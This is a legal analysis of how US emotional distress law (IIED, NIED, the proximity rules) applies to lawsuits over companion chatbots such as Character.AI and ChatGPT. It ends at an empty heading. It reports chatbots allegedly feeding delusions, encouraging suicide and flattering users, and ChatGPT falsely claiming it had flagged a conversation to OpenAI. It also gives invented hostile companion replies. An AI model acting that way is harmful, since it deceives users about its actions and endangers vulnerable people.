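# Emotional distress law as a source of duties for companion chatbot design

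## Emotional distress claims and the chatbot lawsuits

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Emotional distress law is the part of American tort law that determines when someone can sue over mental harm, such as terror, humiliation, grief or a breakdown. Since 2024, families and users have brought tort claims over companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems designed or commonly used for ongoing emotional relationships. They allege that chatbots drew users into dependence, fed their delusions or encouraged suicide. Each US state makes its own tort law, so a conversation that supports a claim in one state may not support one in another.

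Negligence is the most common tort. To win, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and breached it by doing less than a reasonably careful person or company would have done. The claimant must also prove that the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind, and that they suffered damage that the law compensates. Product liability, a related body of law, makes a manufacturer or seller liable for a defective design or a missing warning. In its strict form, the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless.

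Most of the litigation so far has taken place before any evidence was presented. A defendant can ask the court to end a case at the outset by filing a motion to dismiss (California's state courts use a similar procedure, the demurrer). The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. A claimant who survives the motion hasn't proved anything yet, but gains access to the defendant's internal documents and employees, and the pressure to settle rises. Exposure for a developer, meaning the company that trains the model or runs the chatbot, is therefore a realistic chance that a claim survives a motion to dismiss and leads to a settlement or judgment.

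### Two claims and three limits

Intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED) is a claim that extreme and outrageous conduct intentionally or recklessly caused severe emotional distress. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it. Negligent infliction of emotional distress (NIED) is a claim that carelessness caused serious emotional distress, and courts allow it only in limited situations. Many states treat NIED as a separate tort, but California treats it as ordinary negligence with special rules about duty, so a complaint filed there can raise an NIED question without using the name.

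Both claims matter most for stand-alone emotional harm, meaning harm that does not follow from a physical injury to the claimant. A cyclist who breaks a leg when a car hits him can recover for both the injury and the resulting nightmares in an ordinary negligence claim. But if the car narrowly misses him and he suffers only nightmares, he has to rely on emotional distress law.

When a user dies, close relatives can usually sue for wrongful death, but whether they can recover for their grief depends on the state. Florida lets the parents of a dead minor recover for their own mental pain. California compensates a family for the loss of the person's love and company, but not for grief or sorrow. A California parent who wants compensation for anguish therefore needs another claim, and the obvious one to try is negligent infliction of emotional distress (NIED).

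Courts have kept these claims narrow for several reasons. People upset one another every day, and judges did not want to hear a case each time. Distress is easy to feign and hard to disprove. A single careless act can distress a huge number of people, including those who only see the results on television. People also need the freedom to be rude, end a friendship or deliver bad news without being sued.

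These reasons apply unevenly to chatbots. Chat logs record what the chatbot and the user wrote, so plaintiffs have less room to invent the conduct, though the logs cannot prove how much the user suffered. Unlimited liability is a greater worry because one change to a model reaches every user at once, but those users are the company's own customers rather than distant bystanders. The freedom to be unpleasant protects people, and it is much less clear that a commercial product needs it.

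These concerns led to three limits. The outrageousness requirement restricts IIED to conduct beyond what a civilised community tolerates. The proximity rules (the impact, zone-of-danger and bystander rules) restrict recovery for emotional harm to people close enough to a danger or to its victim. Outside those rules, a claimant generally needs either a special relationship with the defendant, such as a patient has with a therapist, or an undertaking by the defendant. An undertaking means that the defendant took on a task for someone's protection or wellbeing and so may have a duty to do it with care.

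### How a companion chatbot's behaviour is made

When a person is cruel, a court can ask what that person intended. But a chatbot's reply results from several layers of engineering, sometimes built by different companies, and a claimant has to find the careless or reckless decision in one of those layers.

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a devoted lover's or a tormentor's, and has no settled manner of its own.

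Developers then shape that raw ability, usually by training the model on example conversations, followed by preference training, which adjusts it towards responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. In a common version, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Engineers fit a reward model that gives each reply a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The scores are based only on raters' choices between replies, so they do not account for how the user is faring a month later unless the developer also collects that information. Since people tend to like agreement and praise, preference training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

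The system prompt consists of written instructions that the chatbot's operator places before the conversation, and users normally do not see it. It can give the model a name, a personality and rules. On Character.AI, the best-known companion platform, users wrote most of the characters themselves, which makes it harder to say who designed a given persona.

Stored memory gives the impression of a continuing relationship. Software saves earlier messages or notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to the text that the model reads next time, but the model itself does not change between conversations. *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, an account of one suit by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law, alleges that OpenAI designed a version of ChatGPT to track past conversations, mirror users' emotions and follow up to prolong engagement.

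Safety filters, the last layer, are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the user's message or the draft reply for danger signs and can block the reply, replace it or add a crisis line. A filter can help the defence as well as the claimant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, brought an early wrongful death suit over ChatGPT. An analysis from the think tank AEI quotes the defence that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Those responses are evidence of care, but they may also be evidence of knowledge, since the system had to detect signs of danger to respond to them.

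The company running a chatbot may control only some of these layers. In 2026 Character.AI's chief executive told a court that the company had saved money by further training openly available models instead of building its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relayed reporting by 404 Media. Others had therefore done the pretraining, but Character.AI could still control the later training, the personas, the memory and the filters.

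### The Character.AI suits

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. In 2024 they returned to Google with dozens of colleagues in a deal worth $2.7 billion to the startup (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Weeks later, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, both founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she alleged that long, intimate exchanges with the platform's chatbots caused his death.

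In May 2025 the federal court in Florida dismissed the IIED claim in her complaint but let most of the case go forward, including the wrongful death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling, which also dealt with a free speech defence, decided only that the surviving claims could proceed.

The claims never reached a jury. A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with all the defendants, who had also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case history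 in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows that the settlement was still pending in late February, while an Orlando law firm claimed a share of the fees. A settlement sets no precedent and is not by itself an admission of liability. The Garcia case is still a clear example of legal exposure, because the defendants lost most of a motion to dismiss and settled less than eight months later.

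On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, but usually not those against its co-defendants. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

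The company was already losing money when it was sued, so it would be a mistake to say that the lawsuits destroyed it. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, and revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The court papers that Bot Mutiny quotes list high costs first, then add potential litigation liabilities and regulatory engagement.

The bankruptcy matters to claimants mainly because of the sale. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it was seeking to sell its assets free and clear of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer on those terms takes the product without the seller's debts, and people with injury claims must seek compensation from whatever money remains in the bankrupt company, its insurers, or other defendants such as Google.

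Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, the brand and the AI models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). As of December 5, the court had not approved either deal. The judge had set a hearing for December 7 and 8, and 42 state attorneys general had objected over the transfer of users' chats, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company still faced private lawsuits, according to the same article.

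### The suits against OpenAI and Google

The litigation now centres on OpenAI and San Francisco. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but the complaints describe people using it as a confidant, so it counts as a companion chatbot in this report. Seven suits were filed together in November 2025, and Batt and Dinçer (2025) suggested in *A Bad Month for Antitrust, Chatbot JCCP Looms, and More* that they might be the start of a mass tort, in which many people sue over the same product. Both work at the organisation behind several of the suits, so they were not neutral, but their prediction has held up.

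In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One judge handles the preparatory stages, but each claimant keeps a separate case. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. In August, with trial still some way off, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

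Some claimants never used the chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself. The son's estate filed its own suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause this suit because of the first, but he refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the model's design caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. He ruled only on which courts may hear the dispute, not on whether OpenAI is liable.

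A larger group of outsiders comes from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a shooter attacked a school in February 2026. Families of seven victims sued in April, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, students, teachers and a principal who were present during the attack filed thirty more complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Their location during the attack matters under the proximity rules.

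In addition to the Character.AI cases, Google faces claims over its own chatbot. A couple in North Carolina allege that the company negligently released a dangerous version of Gemini on school laptops and that the chatbot led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

No published account up to December 5, 2026 reports a verdict or any other ruling on the merits in these private suits. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

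### What the complaints plead

Few of the plaintiffs rely on emotional distress law by name, despite the talk of emotional manipulation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the typical complaint combines product liability and negligence claims, and some plaintiffs add infliction of emotional distress. The suits whose claims have been reported fit that description.

| Suit or group of suits | Claims reported | IIED or NIED | Reported by |
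|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (October 2024) | Strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, Florida consumer law and others | IIED, dismissed in May 2025 | Tech Policy Press |
| Seven suits against OpenAI (November 2025) | Product liability | None listed | Batt and Dinçer |
| Son's estate against OpenAI (December 2025) | Failure to warn, negligence, California unfair competition law | None listed | The Answer San Diego |
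| First seven Tumbler Ridge suits (April 2026) | Negligence, defective product | None listed | Michigan Public |

News reports tend to give only the leading claims, so "none listed" is weaker evidence than the complaint itself would be. Still, the pattern continues in the most recent filings, three more suits that lawyers filed against OpenAI on October 16, 2026. The lawyers' own announcement (Tech Justice Law, 2026) lists wrongful death, manslaughter, negligence, product liability, invasion of privacy and deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, but neither IIED nor NIED.

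It makes sense for a family whose child has died to plead wrongful death and product liability without adding an IIED claim. Neither requires proof of outrageous conduct, and a death removes courts' concern that the harm is trivial or feigned. An IIED claim must meet a harder standard, and Garcia's lawyers lost theirs while keeping most of the others.

It makes less sense for people who survived without a physical injury. Two of the three October plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. To the extent that their harm is psychological, OpenAI can argue that their negligence claim is really an NIED claim and has to meet the same limits. Strict product liability may not help them, since it has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage. Presumably many more users have grievances of this kind than have died,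 and their claims depend on the three limits whatever the complaint calls them.

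## Testing whether conduct is outrageous and reckless

Mariah Hill, Garrett Works and other users who allege psychological harm without physical injury could bring IIED claims, which require neither proximity nor a special relationship. But courts apply a much stricter test to the defendant's conduct.

### The elements and the judge's role

Most courts use the test in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts on Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*. It requires intent or recklessness, extreme and outrageous conduct, causation, and severe distress. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its Restatements summarise the law that state courts have made. A Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it, but nearly every state has adopted this rule, § 46, or something close to it.

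The 1934 Restatement of Torts recognised no liability for deliberately upsetting someone, according to the history in *Outrageous Conduct*, a text for practising lawyers. The 1948 version made people liable if they intentionally caused severe distress without a privilege to do so. The 1965 version extended the rule to recklessness but limited it to extreme and outrageous conduct. The third Restatement, from 2012, keeps that test and replaces "emotional distress" with "emotional harm".

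In *Hoffmann-La Roche Inc. v. Zeltwanger* (2004), the Supreme Court of Texas repeated the Restatement's standard that outrageous conduct must be "atrocious, and utterly intolerable in a civilized community". Mere insults, indignities, threats and annoyances do not qualify. In Missouri, even malicious and intentional conduct is not always outrageous enough, according to LSU Law's *Elements of Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*.

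The judge first decides whether the conduct could count as extreme and outrageous, and sends the question to a jury only if reasonable people could differ. A developer can therefore win on this element at the motion to dismiss.

It is hard to predict whether a court will find conduct outrageous, though. Justice Nathan Hecht, who agreed with the result in *Zeltwanger*, pointed out that the trial judge and at least three appeal judges had found the facts outrageous, while he and at least two colleagues did not. He thought the tort was so subjective that Texas should abolish it.

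The distress must also be more than anyone could reasonably endure. States differ over how a claimant proves this. Washington calls the tort "outrage". In *Kloepfel v. Bokor*, its supreme court did not require objective medical symptoms when it upheld a judgment for a woman whose former partner had harassed her. That approach would help chatbot users who have logs and their own testimony but saw no doctor at the time.

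### What raises conduct above insult

In the leading early case, John Siliznoff, a rubbish collector in the Los Angeles area, took over a customer from a member of the local trade association. The association's representatives demanded payment and threatened to beat him up and damage his truck, so he signed promissory notes. When the association sued to collect on the notes, he counterclaimed for the fear that had made him ill.

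Justice Traynor upheld Siliznoff's award in *State Rubbish Collectors Assn. v. Siliznoff* (1952). The association argued that its threats were not an assault because they concerned only future violence. The California court held that people who intentionally cause mental suffering through serious threats to someone's physical wellbeing are liable whether or not the threats amount to an assault.

Conduct can also be outrageous because the defendant abuses a position of power or knows that the claimant is unusually susceptible to distress. *Emotional distress*, a practice guide by Mathews and Lancaster, lists both factors. California's supreme court considered both in *Alcorn v. Anbro Engineering* (1970), in which a Black truck driver alleged that a superintendent had shouted racial slurs at him and fired him on the spot. The incident was brief, but the superintendent controlled the driver's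 job, and the court allowed the claim to go ahead.

Persistence mattered most in *GTE Southwest v. Bruce* (1999), which the Texas judges described in *Zeltwanger*. A supervisor repeatedly charged at three employees with his fists clenched, stopping just short of their faces and screaming. At least once a day, he made one of them stand in his office while he stared at her for as long as half an hour. The court upheld the judgment against their employer, stressing how severe and regular the abuse was and adding that people must often put up with occasional malicious incidents.

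The conduct in *Slocum v. Food Fair Stores of Florida* (1958) fell short of the standard. A supermarket employee insulted a shopper who asked for a price, and she alleged that the distress brought on a heart attack. Florida's supreme court rejected the claim. It said that unless the speaker has special knowledge of the listener, the test is how the words would affect a person of ordinary sensibilities.

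*Zeltwanger* was a closer case. Joan Zeltwanger, a drug company sales representative, complained that her supervisor told her sexual stories, went through her underwear drawer while checking samples at her home, and screamed at her during a performance review. Three justices thought his behaviour was disgusting but not outrageous in the legal sense. The majority held that the company's own conduct, considered separately from the harassment, was not outrageous in that sense, and did not decide whether the supervisor's was.

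These factors apply unevenly to chatbots. Threats of violence from software are less frightening than threats from a person who can carry them out. A companion chatbot cannot fire anyone, but a claimant could argue that it has power over a user who depends on it for daily comfort. Courts have generally looked for an employer, landlord, official or creditor, so this argument would broaden what counts as power.

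Persistence and susceptibility fit companion chatbots much better, because users tell them about their illnesses and fears and the logs record what followed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If a therapist had knowingly done the same to a patient, a judge would readily call it outrageous.

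Developers will prefer the narrower test that Justice Harriet O'Neill proposed in *Zeltwanger*. She would have required repeated behaviour so forceful and intimidating that a reasonable person would feel immediately threatened or afraid. Few chatbot conversations would meet that standard. But only one other justice joined her opinion, and she was writing about workplaces, where courts want to leave employers free to criticise and discipline staff. Developers of companion chatbots have no comparable need to upset users.

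### Texas and the gap-filling rule

In Texas, an IIED claim over a chatbot can fail even if the conversation was outrageous. Zeltwanger had won about $9.5 million on her IIED claim against the company, while the state's harassment statute would have capped her mental anguish and punitive damages at $300,000. The Supreme Court of Texas took the IIED award away because the tort exists to fill gaps in rare cases where the victim has "no other recognized theory of redress". A claimant whose real complaint is harassment cannot sue for IIED instead of using the harassment statute, even if her statutory claim fails or she never brings one.

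The rule also applies outside harassment cases. The court cited earlier decisions that rejected IIED claims because the real complaint was defamation, assault, false imprisonment or, in one Texas appeal, negligence. If Hill and Works had sued in Texas and added IIED to their negligence and product liability claims, OpenAI could have argued that those claims left no gap for IIED to fill.

Such users could lose on both IIED and negligence in Texas, which has no general claim for negligently causing emotional distress. They would argue that the lack of a negligence claim leaves the kind of gap IIED is meant to fill. *Zeltwanger* does not settle the point, because the legislature had given harassment victims a remedy that covered emotional harm.

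Justice O'Neill objected that claimants might leave out their other claims to protect a more lucrative IIED claim. A defendant would then have to prove that it was liable under some other legal theory. A chatbot developer, for example, would have to argue to a Texas judge that the complaint was really about a negligently designed product.

A plaintiff who wins at trial may still lose the award on appeal. In a case that reached the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2006), a jury had awarded a woman $193,000 for libel, $340,000 for IIED and $30,000 for malicious prosecution, and the trial judge limited her to the IIED award. The appeal judges first had to consider whether she could recover for IIED at all.

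In *Zeltwanger*, the Texas court relied on similar rulings from Missouri, New York and Washington, although the Washington decision allowed a separate emotional distress claim if it rested on different facts. In California, by contrast, plaintiffs routinely plead IIED alongside negligence. Florida courts have often looked for physical contact as well as words, which is a difficulty for a claim about text.

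### Whose conduct and whose state of mind

When an employee harasses someone, the law often attributes both the words and the intention behind them to the employer, but it has no accepted way of finding an intention behind a language model's words.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents that act on people's behalf and create risks but have no intentions of their own. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by using software to do what would make a human employee liable. Ayres and Balkin therefore want courts to use objective standards. A court could presume that the people behind a program intend its reasonably foreseeable consequences, or ask whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk.

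A reasonable-care test would turn the dispute into an ordinary negligence case, subject to the limits on NIED that IIED claimants hope to avoid. The presumption would help claimants more, but it would also treat many careless decisions as intentional, and courts have kept IIED narrow by insisting on that difference. Unless judges accept the presumption, a claimant has to identify people at the company who made a reckless choice.

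The harmful message can show how bad the conduct was, and it may be the only thing in the case that sounds outrageous. But nobody at the developer wrote it, approved it or knew about it when the user read it, so evidence of anyone's state of mind has to come from elsewhere.

People do decide to release a model, usually with test results in front of them. The risks they know about at that stage are general, and releasing a useful product too early looks more like carelessness than cruelty. Similar reasoning helped Zeltwanger's employer, which let managers work unsupervised in cars and private homes. The court accepted that this may have made the harassment easier but found no evidence of a corporate policy endorsing it. A handful of offensive jokes over several years, among 1,000 salespeople, also did not prove a bad company culture.

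A developer with hundreds of millions of users would make the same argument about a handful of terrible conversations. To overcome it, a claimant would want documents showing that the company chose the behaviour, for example by training a persona to resist when users try to leave.

Claimants have their best case when a company carries on after warnings, because by then someone knows what the model does to people. In Zeltwanger's case, the company acted on the warning. She faxed her complaint to head office on August 19, 1994, and the company investigated and dismissed the supervisor soon after a performance review on August 24. The court would have had a very different record if the company had promoted him instead.

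OpenAI's record in 2025 is less clear. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in March the company published a study with troubling findings about heavy users, while executives were receiving emails about strange, revelatory conversations. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was dropped, then revived months later after reports of severe effects on some users. A claimant would call that disregard of a known risk. OpenAI could reply that its staff disagreed in good faith about weak evidence, which is a reasonable defence to recklessness but a less convincing one to negligence.

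Even with good evidence of a warning, the claimant has to connect an outrageous message that nobody intended with a decision to ignore the warning, which may have involved only postponing a feature. The claimant's best argument is that both were part of one course of conduct, in which the company kept supplying vulnerable people with a system it knew would send them such messages. Whether courts will accept this argument is probably the most important open question about IIED and chatbots.

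### How a company's records could show recklessness

Section 2 of the third Restatement defines recklessness in two parts. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position. A precaution against the risk must also be so easy, compared with the size of the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference.

States vary on how much the defendant must have known. California's standard is "reckless disregard of the probability" of causing distress, according to a 1989 appeal reproduced by Alexi. The state's standard jury instructions allow a jury to find this if the defendant gave little or no thought to the likely effects. Texas may require more. In a transcript from the Texas Courts, a lawyer tells the state's supreme court that recklessness requires actual awareness, based on an earlier concurring opinion. This was a lawyer's argument,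 not a ruling, but a developer sued in Texas would make it too.

Chat logs are good evidence of the conversation but much weaker evidence that anyone at the company knew about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the complete logs of a man named Brooks who spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Because such a message can be false, it does not prove that the company had notice.

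Complaints and human review are better evidence because they put a particular conversation before a particular employee. OpenAI says that trained human reviewers work alongside the detection system in its parental controls. If a reviewer read a claimant's messages and did nothing, the company would find it much harder to argue that it knew only about risks in general. But the team may have been too small to respond. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A backlog makes it less likely that anyone saw a given conversation, but the claimant would question the company's decision about how many reviewers to hire.

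Internal tests show what the company knew about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) compared an updated GPT-5 with the version released that August, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. OpenAI used automated graders to judge how often each version behaved as the company wanted.

| Difficult conversations about | August version | October version |
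|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

A user who suffered a breakdown in September 2025 would want to know when OpenAI first saw the 27% figure. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce failures, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the figure does not mean that 73% of people in crisis received a bad reply. It still shows that the company had identified a specific weakness, and by October OpenAI had shown that it could largely fix the problem.

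Under federal evidence rules, and similar rules in many states, claimants generally cannot use a later safety improvement, such as the October update, to prove that the defendant was at fault. Courts often admit the tests that led to the improvement, though, so a jury could still see the August score.

Outsiders can also put a company on notice. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated October 7, 2026, reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that the system sent only two alerts across 450 test prompts. OpenAI disputed the findings. A company may doubt an outside test without being reckless, provided it has a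 reason, but from that date it would struggle to claim that it had not been warned.

Evidence that a precaution had little downside may be just as damaging. OpenAI has tested short safety summaries, which carry warning signs from earlier messages into later replies. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them. A developer who left out a similar feature therefore could not easily defend that choice by arguing that the feature would have made everyday conversations worse.

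### From a share of users to one person

OpenAI's October 2025 article also estimated the share of users who show signs of trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted each share into a number of people by multiplying it by 800 million, roughly the number of weekly users at the time. By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

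| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | About one user in | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 670 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 1,430 | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 670 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

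The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since 2025, which may be wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer ones. In October 2026 it said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), but these figures don't measure distress.

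The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The rows also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of a billion people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful.

Under the third Restatement, people intend a result if they are substantially certain it will happen. The comments to § 1 limit this rule to cases where the defendant knows the harm will reach a particular person or someone in a small, localised group. Without that limit, every carmaker would intend the crashes it can predict statistically. So a company with 1.2 billion users does not intend harm merely because it knows from these numbers that some conversation this week will almost certainly go badly wrong.

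Recklessness has no such explicit restriction. Even so, the 0.15% figure for users in crisis is weak evidence of recklessness by itself. It shows a developer that it has vulnerable customers, but not how often the chatbot responds badly, how often a bad response causes severe distress, or whether the company has an easy remedy. A developer that also knew all of this and did nothing would have disregarded a serious risk to its users as a group.

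Flagging an individual account brings the developer much closer to knowing about a risk to a particular person. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 of every million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that a detector catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 others. About 57% of the 700 flagged users are then in crisis. Without the flag, the developer would know only that each user had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in crisis.

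Real flags can also be misleading. OpenAI has described an automated reviewer that flagged a user for possible emotional distress because the user mentioned being distressed in a message asking someone for a gift card. The reviewer also treated the request as a possible romance scam.

OpenAI is already relying on its lack of individual knowledge in another kind of case. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

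California makes individual knowledge still more important by also requiring that the defendant directed the conduct at the claimant, or acted in the presence of a claimant it knew was there. In *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991), families alleged that funeral businesses had secretly mutilated their relatives' bodies. The California Supreme Court would not let them sue for IIED, because the businesses had not aimed the conduct at them or carried it out in front of them.

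A chatbot user is in a stronger position than those families, because the system composed each message for that user and may have drawn on stored personal details. If the court treats the messages as the developer's conduct, the requirement is easy to meet. If it treats the release of the system as the conduct, the developer directed that conduct at the public at large, but the claimant can still meet the requirement with evidence that staff knew about this user, or a small group of flagged users, and left the system running for them.

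### Does the rule discourage measurement?

If knowing about a harm exposes a developer to liability, a cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to look for it. There is some evidence that OpenAI did not look early on, but none that lawyers were the reason. An investigation printed in Khaleej Times into how OpenAI handled users who lost touch with reality found that the company's investigators had been searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests before ChatGPT began flattering users and encouraging delusions, and so did not know about the problem.

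Ignorance of a risk gives a developer only limited protection. Under § 2, knowing facts that make the risk obvious is enough, and after two years of lawsuits and press reports, no companion developer can plausibly deny that it is. California's jury instruction covers defendants who gave the matter no thought. Most claimants also plead negligence, which is judged by what a reasonable company would have found out. A developer that refuses to test may therefore avoid liability for IIED but strengthen the claimant's negligence case.

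The incentive to avoid learning about risks is strongest where a court requires actual awareness, as the Texas lawyer argued, and where a developer is deciding whether to monitor individual users. Knowing that 0.15% of users are at risk creates little legal exposure, but having a list of their accounts creates a lot, even though the company needs the list to help them. A developer that makes such a list therefore needs staff and procedures to act on it. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a prompt response to a bad test result as strong evidence against recklessness, which seems consistent with the ordinary meaning of disregarding a risk.

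### Four invented exchanges

The exchanges below are hypothetical. The grades are predictions for a state that follows § 46 and has no gap-filling rule, assuming the user can prove severe distress.

| Invented exchange | Outrageous? | Reckless? |
|---|---|---|
| A companion tells an adult, once, that his poem is worthless and he is boring | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| A woman discloses an eating disorder, and the companion ridicules her body almost daily for six weeks, even after she asks it to stop | Probably a question for the jury | Depends on whether flags or complaints reached the developer |
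| A boy says he is 13, and the companion declares its love and begs him to stay whenever he tries to leave | Probably a question for the jury | Strong case if the developer knew that minors were receiving romantic messages |
| A man says he has been thinking about suicide, and the companion replies that nobody would miss him | Very likely a question for the jury | Weak case if the failure was isolated, strong if the developer had seen it before and carried on |

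The man with the poem is in much the same position as the shopper in *Slocum*. A cruel remark to an adult with no known vulnerability is an insult, and the companion has no power over his job or home.

In the eating disorder case, the woman's susceptibility and the persistence of the ridicule both support the claim. The companion's stored memory might contain her disclosure, which would make the ridicule look targeted. But a stored disclosure doesn't mean that any employee knew about it, so the claim is much stronger if she complained or a reviewer saw a flag. The developer would also check whether she had asked for a harsh persona. If she had, her later request to stop matters a great deal.

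Most people would find the romantic messages to a 13-year-old intolerable, and his stated age makes his vulnerability clear. He is likely to have trouble proving the severe distress that the table assumes. He may have enjoyed the attention, and the harm may appear only months later, when he has lost his friends or the chats end. His parents would have trouble bringing their own IIED claim. § 46 generally covers a parent's distress over outrageous conduct directed at a child only if the parent was present, and these conversations usually happen in private.

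The reply to the suicidal man could be outrageous even as a single message, because he had just disclosed how vulnerable he was. The parties would then argue about the developer's state of mind. If the developer's records show thousands of similar disclosures to which the model responded well, this reply looks like a malfunction. If its own testers had produced nearly the same reply a month earlier and managers left the model running unchanged, a jury could reasonably conclude that the managers knew the risk and disregarded it.

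## Working out who can sue under the proximity rules

A claimant who cannot prove that anyone at the developer was reckless can still allege carelessness, but if the harm is purely emotional, the proximity rules limit who can sue. Courts developed these rules for collisions, explosions and falling objects, where it is usually obvious who was near the danger, but it is much less clear what counts as being near a chatbot conversation.

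### What Allan Brooks alleges

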